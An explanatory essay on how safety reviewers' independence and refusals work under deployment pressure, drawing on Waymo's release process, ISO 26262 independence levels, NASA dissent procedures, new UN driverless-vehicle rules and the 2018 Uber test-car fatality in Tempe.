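# Independent safety reviewers and pressure to deploy: what happens when an engineer says no

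## What a safety reviewer does and what a refusal can mean

A safety reviewer judges whether a product is safe enough to release. Makers of cars, aircraft, reactors, medicines and AI systems all rely on safety reviewers. Some reviewers helped build the product, and others have never worked for the company. The reviewer usually doesn't decide whether to release the product. That decision is made by the release authority, a person or body that often has a deadline to meet.

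A safety reviewer has to work out how much risk remains after all the engineering and whether it is tolerable, because the standard is rarely zero risk. Automotive engineers, for example, define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar process for the most capable AI models. A company sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, compares the risk it finds with those criteria, and may release the model if the risk is acceptable. The hard step is combining many separate risks into one judgment about the whole system, and the methods for this remain underdeveloped in frontier AI. Where no formula settles the matter, competent people can disagree in good faith, and pressure to deploy can sway their judgment.

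### One release decision from start to finish

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has published a fairly detailed account of how it approves its driving software. Under the procedure in Waymo (2020), every new software version, major hardware change or significant expansion of driving conditions needs its own decision on readiness.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release. For collision avoidance, engineers run the software through groups of scenarios in which another road user causes a conflict, and compare the results with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Each group has its own minimum score. Another criterion compares the predicted rate of collisions per million miles, sorted by severity, with a human benchmark. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour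 near pedestrians and cyclists, and the handling of known faults. Waymo sets its targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after seeing the results. The paper omits the numerical targets, so an outsider cannot use it to check how narrowly a release passed.

Each criterion has an owner, an expert who runs the method, writes a report on the candidate and presents it. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. In Waymo's 2020 description, the board consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, so executives responsible for shipping the product share the decision with those responsible for checking it.

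Besides approving or rejecting a deployment, the board can cap the number of miles the fleet may drive, exclude conditions such as dense fog, favour some cities over others or slow the rollout. If the software is not ready, Waymo delays the step while engineers deal with the critical issues. Favarò and colleagues write that a single event has been enough to block an entire deployment or to restrict a service already running. After launch, on-call engineers can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour. All this is the company's own description of its procedure, which is weaker evidence than the record of a disputed case would be.

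### Three kinds of reviewer

A reviewer is independent to the degree that their reporting line, pay, promotion and resources lie outside the control of those who want the release. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes between an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation, and ISO 26262 applies a similar scale to cars. According to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from the industrial control equipment maker Yokogawa, the higher the safety level a process plant's system must reach, the more independent its assessor must be, and an assessment must take place before the plant starts up.

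The nearest reviewer is a colleague on another team, who knows the product and can start right away but may share a manager and a deadline with the people who built it. Familiarity with the work also creates bias. The Waymo specialists who check the company's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) include the owners of the methods it describes. Waymo therefore has a separate team write the document and adds another internal reviewer to look for bias.

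An internal safety department has its own managers, and its strength depends a good deal on who funds it. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a NASA safety organisation that depended on the agency for both funding and authority. It lost staff to cost-cutting and could not run its own tests to challenge the engineers' assessments.

Outside assessors and regulators face the least schedule pressure, but they usually have the least access to the facts. NASA's external safety panel, which Vaughan credits with real independence, inspected only infrequently. A regulator may have legal power to back a refusal, while an assessor normally works under a contract with the company and examines what the contract covers. In 2025 the testing firm TÜV SÜD spent several months auditing two Waymo programmes. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read policy documents, interviewed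 staff and confirmed that the company managed its safety case in line with industry guidance. That finding concerns the process, and a company with a sound process can still have a bad release.

A safety reviewer who works for the same company as the developers may still count as independent. Omron, another equipment maker, notes that under IEC 61508 an in-house group may count as an independent organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers, but that some firms may have to hire an outsider to find even one independent person.

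### What force a refusal has

At its weakest, a refusal is advice. The release authority can read it, disagree and launch without having to reply. Much expert review works this way. At Waymo, no single criterion outranks the others, so a poor report on one informs the overall judgment but doesn't decide it.

A formal dissent is a written objection that the organisation must record and answer, though it need not agree. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes NASA's version for staff at the Goddard Space Flight Center. Anyone, however junior, may file one against a decision they judge contrary to the agency's interests and important enough for higher management. The two sides first agree on what the disagreement is. Each then gives its view of the risks and identifies the specific points in dispute, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still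 unsatisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the NASA Administrator, and the rules forbid retribution. Under the earlier procedure in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the dissenter received a documented decision, which also went into the project's record.

Stop-work authority is the right of any worker to halt an activity on safety grounds until someone has examined the concern. US federal rules for offshore oil (eCFR) give this right to everyone on a facility, "without fear of reprisal". Whoever receives the order to stop must obey immediately. Work resumes when the person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger is absent or over, and someone must put that decision in writing as soon as practicable. The right applies only to imminent danger, so a rule of this kind would give little help to an engineer who thinks that next spring's software will be unsafe.

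A veto is a refusal that stops the release until the refuser or a named higher body lifts it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) requires drug manufacturers to give this power to a quality control unit, which can approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. NASA's "technical authorities" are engineers and safety officers whose funding and chain of command are separate from the project's. They have held a comparable power over technical requirements. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, which come from an older version of the system, a technical authority's directions were binding on the project manager, who could accept them or ask for a review at a higher level.

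What happens after a refusal varies as much as the refusal does. Often engineers fix the product and the reviewer signs. Sometimes the release authority overrules the reviewer on the record. In 2006, NASA's safety director and chief engineer both voted "no-go" on a shuttle launch and wrote on the flight certificate why they still did not oppose the Administrator's decision to fly (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*).

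The reviewer may also change position. A reviewer who withdraws an objection because of new evidence has done the job properly. Another may give way to undue pressure, which means threats, schedule demands or inducements meant to change a finding. Both sign the same form, so an outsider may be unable to tell which happened unless the reasons are recorded. Managers can also replace the reviewer. Dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming someone for raising a concern is retaliation. A company can fix the fault and still push out the engineer who found it. A reviewer who has run out of internal options may resign or turn to whistleblowing, which means reporting a danger or a breach of law to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

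### Why pressure arises without bad intent

Suppose a reviewer finds a fault that has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a serious crash over the next year and will take a month to repair. If the company repairs it, the lost month appears in the accounts, but nobody ever learns whether the crash would have happened. If the company launches anyway, then forty-nine times in fifty nothing goes wrong and the reviewer looks overcautious. This can make launching attractive even to people who are not callous. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is about why companies get so little from quality-improvement programmes, not about safety review, but its title also describes the reviewer's position.

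When an organisation repeatedly departs from its own standard and nothing bad follows, the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", an idea she developed from the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says she expected to find managers breaking rules but found people following them. Warnings were mixed with reassuring flights, looked like one-off events, or came so often that they seemed routine. People then used each approval as evidence for the next.

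A reviewer who objects after a series of approvals is arguing against all of them, perhaps including their own. The reviewer may also be working from a summary that the project team wrote. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the way information moves through the organisation conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, without anyone hiding anything.

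### For and against a strong veto

Delay can also lead to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and improve with use. By 2070 they save about 1.1 million American lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the total is 580,000. In all 500 scenarios, early introduction saves more lives in the long run.

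The 10% safety improvement is an assumption in the model, and a reviewer has to find out whether it is true. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety, and warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry. She guessed that the right time to deploy was somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

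The argument has grown stronger since, because there is now crash data to support it. Waymo (2026) calculates that over 270 million autonomous miles, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The figures also come from software that had already passed a review, so they don't show how safe the next version would be, or how the cars would do on a new kind of road. Still, a reviewer who kept such a fleet off the road for months over a trivial fault would probably cause injuries, and nobody would trace them back to the refusal.

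Reviewers can also be wrong, and a veto can distort their incentives. A reviewer who is blamed for every crash but never for a delay has good reason to refuse whenever in doubt. Even a weaker power, such as formal dissent, can slow an organisation down. Hyde and colleagues use "churn" for cases where the mere threat of a formal dissent holds up decisions. They also use it for the more common case where people keep contesting a risk that the project has accepted but never file the dissent that would force a ruling.

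The case for a veto is that advice alone can fail when the evidence is unclear. Vaughan found that NASA did stop flying to fix obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but that its schedule left no room for thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. A reviewer most needs a veto for these ambiguous problems, but is also most likely to be wrong about them.

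The most reasonable compromise seems to be a refusal that takes effect immediately but that a named superior can lift in writing. This prevents a reviewer from blocking a product indefinitely on a hunch, while requiring the superior to sign any decision to override the objection. Partial approvals like Waymo's also help, because "fewer cars, in clear weather" is easier to say and to accept than "no". Much still depends on who the superior is, since a superior whose bonus depends on the launch date may treat the refusal as little more than advice.

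### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

1. Who controls the reviewer's career? This includes pay, promotion, budget and the power to move the reviewer to other work.
2. What force does a refusal have: advice, a formal dissent, stop-work authority or a veto?
3. Who may overrule the refusal, and must that person give reasons in writing?
4. Who outside the organisation learns of it, and do they learn before the release or only after an accident?
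5. What became of the person who objected? Colleagues will know the answer, and it will affect whether the next one speaks up.

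## How car-safety standards make reviewers independent

Carmakers take their rules for independent review mainly from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics and software. The management rules, including those on who may check whose work, are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018). This is the second edition, and UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the earliest date for the third.

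How much checking a system needs depends on its ASIL (Automotive Safety Integrity Level), a grade from A to D. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity (how badly people could be hurt, S1 to S3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, E1 to E4) and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm, C1 to C3). A lookup table in the standard turns these ratings into a grade, and the grade depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. Steering that swerves by itself on a motorway scores S3, E4 and C3, so it gets ASIL D.

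The grade attaches to a safety goal, and the hardware and software that serve the goal inherit it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), a guideline to the standard's first edition, gives the example of an airbag. The hazard is that it goes off unexpectedly, and the safety goal is that it deploys only in a crash that requires it.

### Three confirmation measures

Most checking happens inside the project, where engineers test the system and review one another's designs. The standard calls this verification. It adds three "confirmation measures", carried out by people with some independence from the work.

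In a confirmation review, the reviewer judges whether one document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, meets the standard's objectives. A reviewer of the steering system's hazard analysis might ask why the team rated a particular fault as easy for the driver to control.

In a functional safety audit, the auditor checks whether the team followed the process that its safety plan and the standard required, for example whether engineers tested a software change before adding it to the product.

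In a functional safety assessment, the assessor judges the product. They draw on the reviews and audits but must also decide whether the safety mechanisms work well enough. Kugler Maag Cie, a firm that performs these assessments, says in its practice guide *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018* that an assessment differs from an audit because the assessor has to understand and evaluate the technical solution.

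Kugler Maag Cie acknowledges that assessors cannot check documents and software as carefully as the developers should. Part of the assessor's job is therefore to find out how far to trust other people's checks. The guide recommends asking whether the test results come from the software version that will go into production, since companies often have trouble keeping track of their versions.

Cars add a further difficulty because suppliers do so much of the work. An assessment at a supplier covers only that supplier's part. Under ISO's guideline, the vehicle maker appoints someone to judge the complete function, and that person may rely partly on the suppliers' reports. Vaughan's "structural secrecy" could arise here too, since a doubt that a supplier's engineer expressed strongly may reach the final assessor as one line in a summary.

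### Independence levels I0 to I3

Part 2 sets a level of independence for each confirmation measure:

- **I0**: the company should carry out the measure, and if it does, it must use someone other than the author of the work.
- **I1**: the company must carry out the measure, using someone other than the author.
- **I2**: the reviewer must also come from outside the team that did the work, and must not report to the same direct superior.
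- **I3**: the reviewer must be independent of the department that did the work in management, resources and release authority.

These are the main entries in the 2018 edition. A dash means that the standard neither requires nor recommends the measure.

| Confirmation measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis and risk assessment | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
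| Review of the safety plan | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the safety analyses | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the integration and test strategy | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Review of the safety case | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

Older summaries can show lower levels in the ASIL A column. ISO's guideline explains that the first edition required an ASIL A project to have its hazard analysis and safety analyses reviewed, but left the rest largely optional.

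The hazard analysis needs an I3 reviewer at every grade because the analysis sets the grade. A team that could approve its own hazard ratings could lower them and so reduce the scrutiny of all its later work.

### What I3 does and doesn't demand

I3 requires independence in management, resources and release authority. The head of the steering department cannot also be the assessor's boss, and the department cannot control the assessor's budget or staff. The person who decides whether the department's work ships cannot have power over the assessor.

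An outside firm or another department of the same company can meet these conditions. Kugler Maag Cie adds that nobody may give the assessor instructions, and that the assessor must have access to all relevant information and is solely responsible for the result, even when less independent colleagues help.

I3's weakness is that it defines the assessor's independence relative to a department, and in most companies two departments eventually share a superior. If the head of engineering runs both the steering department and the safety department, the two may be separate on paper while one executive controls both budgets and has to meet the launch date. The definition also leaves out the assessor's bonus, promotion prospects and protection from dismissal, which also affect a safety reviewer's independence.

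The standard deals with pressure in an annex on safety culture. The annex lists signs of a poor culture, including rewards that favour cost and schedule over safety, and assessors who are unduly influenced by the people whose work they assess. But ISO labels the annex "informative", so a company can ignore the advice and still comply.

### What an assessor may conclude

The assessor ends with one of three recommendations. Acceptance means the product has met the standard's objectives. Conditional acceptance means the assessor considers the product functionally safe despite some open issues, and lists what the company must still do. Rejection means the assessor isn't convinced that the product is functionally safe. The developers must then correct the problem and have the product assessed again.

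All three are recommendations, which matters both legally and practically. Kugler Maag Cie notes in its guide that even a favourable report is not a safety certificate for the product. It also reads the standard as requiring a positive report before every production release at ASIL C or D. The release clause is looser. It makes release depend on sufficient evidence that the product is functionally safe, with the safety case and the assessment as the main evidence. It also requires the signature of a named person, who is the release authority rather than the assessor.

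### A steering system rejected seven weeks before production

Suppose a carmaker is about to start building a car with electric power steering. The motor is strong enough to turn the wheels against the driver's wishes, so the safety goal is rated ASIL D. The engineers have split the job between a main controller and a monitor that cuts power to the motor if the controller misbehaves. ISO 26262 lets them develop each part to ASIL B if no single fault can defeat both.

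Seven weeks before production, an assessor from the company's central safety department notices that the controller and the monitor draw power from the same voltage regulator. The team's analysis of shared failures omits the shared regulator. If the regulator fails in a particular way, the controller could send a wrong command just as the monitor stops working. The assessor recommends rejection.

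1. The assessor writes a report that identifies the documents and versions examined and explains the shortcoming. The assessment counts as ASIL D work, and therefore needs an I3 assessor, because the grade of the whole function's safety goal applies even though each part is only ASIL B.
2. The project manager must start corrective action. Finding a fix is the developers' job, since an assessor who designed one would end up judging their own work.
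3. The engineers might give the monitor its own power supply. They then redo the analysis of shared failures, repeat the affected tests and update the safety case. Independent reviewers check the revised analysis and safety case.
4. An assessor repeats the assessment and looks at whether the fix deals with the original finding.
5. The release authority signs for a specific version and configuration of the product.

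A new circuit board can easily take longer than seven weeks. Meanwhile, the factory has hired its workers and the suppliers have started shipping parts. The company cannot claim that it followed ISO 26262 if it ignores the rejection, but the standard cannot stop the production line.

The mildest option for a manager determined to start on time is to press for conditional acceptance, perhaps with a software check now and the new board in six months. This could be a good engineering solution. But conditional acceptance requires the assessor to believe that the car is safe today, and a manager under pressure has an incentive to present "probably safe until the fix arrives" as the same thing.

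The manager could also reopen the hazard analysis. If the team can show that a driver could usually hold the wheel against the motor, controllability falls from C3 to C2, the total falls from 10 to 9, and the function becomes ASIL C. The company would still need an assessment, but the assessor could come from another team in the same department. Sometimes the original rating was too pessimistic. An I3 reviewer must approve the change, and should be suspicious if the team lowers the rating a few weeks before launch.

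Another route is to change the assessor. The standard requires a repeat assessment after a rejection, but it doesn't require the same person to carry it out. The new assessor may correct a mistake, or may have been chosen because they would agree.

Finally, the release authority can sign anyway. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, explains that ISO 26262 is not an EU or UN regulation and that a vehicle can get official approval for sale without it. A separate UN regulation covers steering, and in countries that apply it, a testing body examines the maker's safety concept. But ISO 26262 doesn't require anyone to send that body the assessor's report.

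The assessor's refusal is stronger than advice but weaker than a veto. The company must respond to it, and a manager may well stop the deployment for fear that a court could read the written refusal after a crash.

### Software that works as designed and still drives badly

The steering example involves a malfunction, but a self-driving car can be dangerous even when nothing malfunctions. Its camera, computer and software may all work as designed while a neural network, a program that learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules, fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. ISO states that ISO 26262 does not address a system's nominal performance, so the standard largely does not cover this kind of mistake.

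ISO 21448 fills the gap by covering hazards from functions that are correct but inadequate, according to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Engineers look for situations in which the system behaves dangerously, improve the system or restrict where it may drive, and then estimate how many dangerous situations remain undiscovered. The evaluation before release can again end in acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. ISO 21448 has no counterpart to the ISO 26262 table that matches independence levels I0 to I3 with each grade of risk, so a company has more freedom to choose who makes that judgment.

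ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards to components that use machine learning. It gives guidance on training data and on how to argue that a learned component is safe enough, but leaves the basic arrangements for independent review to the older standards. According to UL Solutions, the next edition of ISO 26262 will have to be consistent with ISO/PAS 8800 and will also include more guidance on training data.

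*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for cars that do all the driving, even if only under certain conditions. The American standard UL 4600 approaches the problem through the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which extended the standard to driverless trucks.

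UL 4600 is partly a long list of things a developer might forget. According to the scope text on GlobalSpec, the developer must consider each listed item and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it. The car does not have to handle every situation perfectly. For example, it might pull over in heavy snow, if the developer can show that this is safe enough. Compliance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 counts as evidence in this larger argument.

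The developer first assesses its own safety case, and an independent assessor then examines it. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) records that the second edition renamed the developer's check from "self-audit" to "self-assessment", a sensible change because "audit" suggests an outsider. As under I3, the independent assessor can work for the same company if they are separate enough from the developers.

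Independence probably matters more when assessing a driverless car under UL 4600 than when assessing a steering motor. The car's assessor may have to object that the company has tested too few night-time scenarios, even though no rule sets how many are enough. An executive with a launch date can dismiss that objection as personal opinion more easily than a finding that the motor is missing a power supply.

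### The UN regulation on automated driving

A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The regulation takes the same approach. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it combines a safety case with a safety management system, meaning an organisation's standing policies and procedures for finding, judging and controlling risk.

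An outsider may have to examine the company as well as the car, because the first global rules for driverless vehicles also cover how manufacturers manage safety. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists the main duties. Manufacturers need audited safety governance covering the system's whole life, credible tests, and structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report how the cars perform in service, and fit them with a device that stores driving data.

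According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, the regulation uses this assurance process instead of explicit performance figures, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. That makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but it relies heavily on the auditor's judgment. An audit could help internal reviewers a lot if the auditor asks to see past objections and what became of them, but an auditor who only checks that a procedure for objections exists would learn much less.

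The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says the rules take effect in January 2027, but that doesn't automatically make them binding everywhere. Sidley explains that each country has to implement the global technical regulation through its own rule-making. According to Xinhua, the United States, the EU, China, Japan, Britain and Canada have all endorsed the regulation, but each must still implement it.

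The auditor's independence may also vary by country. In Europe, a government authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, so the obvious auditor is that authority or a testing body it appoints. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, so a company there could choose its own auditor unless the United States creates a new approval step.

### Does Waymo's safety department have a veto?

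*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) observes that many developers publish reports on how they assure safety. Few explain who can stop a launch. Waymo is an exception, and says the decision rests with its Safety Board.

The published procedure doesn't give the board's safety executives a veto over their colleagues from engineering and product. Waymo has blocked deployments, which suggests that the board takes bad news seriously, but those cases don't show what happens when the safety executives want to wait and everyone else wants to launch.

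Waymo's arrangement also differs from I3 because it gives safety executives seats on the release authority, while ISO 26262 keeps the assessor separate from it. A seat gives an executive influence, since they can argue, negotiate a smaller launch and hear the other side's reasons. But it also makes them partly responsible for the schedule, and an executive who has voted for several releases may find it awkward to oppose the next one.

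The power to stop is clearer once the cars are on the road, when the on-call engineers have it. The published procedure gives no individual a similar power over a launch. This makes some sense, because a danger on the road is urgent and a doubt about next month's software usually isn't. But a reviewer who doesn't persuade the board has to wait for problems on the road to confirm the doubt.

### The assessor's customer is the company

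The vehicle maker appoints the assessor and, if the assessor is an employee, pays their salary. An outside firm negotiates the scope, process and price of the assessment with the maker. Kugler Maag Cie insists that payment never depend on a positive report. This removes the most direct incentive to write one, but an outside firm may still worry about getting the next contract.

Many assessors also sell other services. Kugler Maag Cie offers management consulting and help with setting up safety management systems. DNV's *Functional safety for road vehicles* advertises process improvement and training alongside assessment and certification. A firm that helped design a client's safety process has a reason to find that the process works, although this isn't evidence that its reports are biased, and it can assign different people to each job. A field experiment on pollution auditors, described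 in a later section, found that they reported more truthfully when the companies they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

According to ZVEI, the car industry has no qualification scheme for assessors, and carmakers don't expect assessment companies to be accredited. The industry relies on experience and reputation instead. But reputation can help lenient assessors as well as strict ones, since a project manager in a hurry may prefer an assessor known for being easy to work with.

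The industry's best reply is that contracts and liability rules give companies reason to follow the standard even where no law mentions it. ZVEI says most contracts for car electronics require compliance with ISO 26262, so a supplier that skips an assessment breaks its contract. The carmaker is also likely to examine the supplier's safety work thoroughly. If someone is hurt, German law makes the manufacturer pay unless it can prove that it used state-of-the-art methods, and individuals may face prison for gross negligence. ZVEI says that only a judge can decide whether ISO 26262 was necessary in a given case, and that companies should assume it was until a court rules.

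This argument works well for suppliers, because a supplier has a customer who can refuse the part. A carmaker has no such customer for the finished car, and a robotaxi company that runs its own fleet doesn't even sell the vehicle. The main threat to these companies is a lawsuit after an injury. An internal reviewer can cite that threat, but executives may discount it if they think a crash is unlikely.

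Companies can also reduce the pressure on assessors by starting assessments early. Kugler Maag Cie recommends a first interim assessment soon after the hazard analysis, another once the safety concept exists, and a third when the electronics are in test cars. An assessor who had seen the steering design at the concept stage could have questioned the shared voltage regulator before it was built. Early assessment helps protect independence because it's much easier to say no when the fix takes an afternoon. But it also makes assessors familiar with the design, and an assessor who has approved it at three stages has a stake in it by the fourth.

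The largest gap in the United States is that no general federal rule requires a company to follow ISO 26262 or UL 4600 before it puts a self-driving car on the road. The federal regulator can investigate and order a recall, but usually after the vehicle is already in use. UL Standards & Engagement says driverless trucks already share the road with other drivers in nearly 40 states, and describes a bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, that aims to create the first federal framework for them. Companies that adopt the standards voluntarily may apply them with great care, but Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, had no dedicated safety department.

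## Uber's test cars in Arizona: a warning with nobody assigned to receive it

The ride-hailing company Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. ATG, which had no safety department, employed over 1,000 people by early 2018. In Tempe, a city next to Phoenix, 254 "vehicle operators" took turns in 40 modified Volvos, mostly on an 11.2-mile loop. The software drove, while the operator watched the road and took over if something went wrong. The fullest account of what followed is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't assign legal blame.

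### From two operators to one

ATG originally put two operators in each car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to steer or brake, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual that the car or other road users did. In September and October 2017, ATG gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made note-taking easier, and it told investigators the change was an operational decision that let it run more test cars.

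The NTSB accepts that the tablet simplified the work, but the remaining operator had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to use it. There was also no longer a second person to watch the road, or whose presence reminded the operator to pay attention. ATG encouraged operators to report one another for breaking the rules, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to see a violation.

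ATG had already weakened other protections. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but ATG switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. ATG's software also delayed emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. If a collision was unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

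Each decision had a technical or practical reason. Together they left a single operator as the main protection against a crash. ATG had no safety manager whose job was to consider their combined effect.

### Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager at ATG who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, and Jon Thomason, the vice president of software. The email became public nine months later through The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, which places Miller in the testing-operations group. The BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* calls him operations manager for self-driving trucks.

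Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. In February, a car was damaged nearly every other day. Some operators seemed poorly vetted or trained, and operators were rarely fired for repeated infractions. According to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*, he described a car in Pittsburgh that swerved onto a sidewalk and said managers "essentially ignored" the incident for days until he raised it. He wrote that the same behaviour might have grounded Waymo's whole fleet for weeks.

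He also proposed putting two operators in every car again and letting junior employees shut down testing if they saw a safety problem. MyJoyOnline, which republished the BBC's story, adds that he asked Uber to cut the fleet by up to 85%, stop tests after every accident and review each incident immediately.

The executives reportedly didn't reply. Gizmodo, summarising The Information's reporting, says that Miller's superior told him the team would look into the matter. Miller left for another job three days after sending the email. These accounts don't suggest that Uber pushed him out, so this is a case of a neglected warning rather than retaliation.

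Decent evidence supports his complaints. The Information checked them with 15 former and five current employees, and ATG's own records support what he wrote about discipline. ATG was supposed to dismiss operators who used a phone while driving, but of the 18 whom managers caught between April 2017 and February 2018, it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

The collision figures are harder to reconcile. Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. Most were minor rear-end collisions. Miller may have been counting scrapes that happened while a person was driving, or ones too small to reach the NTSB's list. An executive could therefore have read the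 email as a complaint about minor damage.

### The crash on 18 March

Five days after the email, at 9:58 p.m. on a Sunday, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An ATG car was approaching at about 45 miles per hour.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. At each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an emergency and the one-second delay began. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

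The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

People at ATG knew that pedestrians crossed mid-block, but the software had no provision for them. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the training course covered them.

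### The NTSB's findings on the organisation

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing failures by ATG: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to ATG's "inadequate safety culture". It also listed as contributing factors the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

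The rest of the analysis does not excuse the company, even though the operator comes first. Research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. A company that relies on one person to watch a fairly reliable machine for hours should expect that person's attention to lapse. ATG therefore had good reason to expect that an operator would break a clear rule, as Vasquez did.

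ATG had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. The person running the tests was therefore also responsible for judging their risk, which is close to the opposite of the I3 independence that ISO 26262 requires for its most critical assessments. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that ATG did have a technical System Safety team. However, ATG had no separate group responsible for how the cars operated on the road.

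ATG also did little to oversee the operators. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. ATG had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### Could Uber have prevented the crash in five days?

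Uber could have prevented the crash by grounding the fleet. ATG showed this was feasible on 19 March, the day after the crash, when it stopped testing on public roads in every city where it operated.

Miller's smaller proposals would have reduced the risk by different amounts. If Uber had cut its fleet by 85% at every test site, six of the 40 cars in Tempe would have stayed in use, and the chance that one of them encountered Herzberg that night would have fallen by roughly the same percentage.

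A second operator would probably have helped too, because people are less likely to watch television for 40 minutes beside a colleague whose job includes noticing mistakes. But the colleague might have been looking at the tablet, and would have needed time to shout a warning. Staffing was not an obvious obstacle. The NTSB's shift schedule lists ten teams, three of which overlapped on Sunday evenings. If the teams were about equal in size, about 75 operators were on duty when the crash happened, nearly two for each car.

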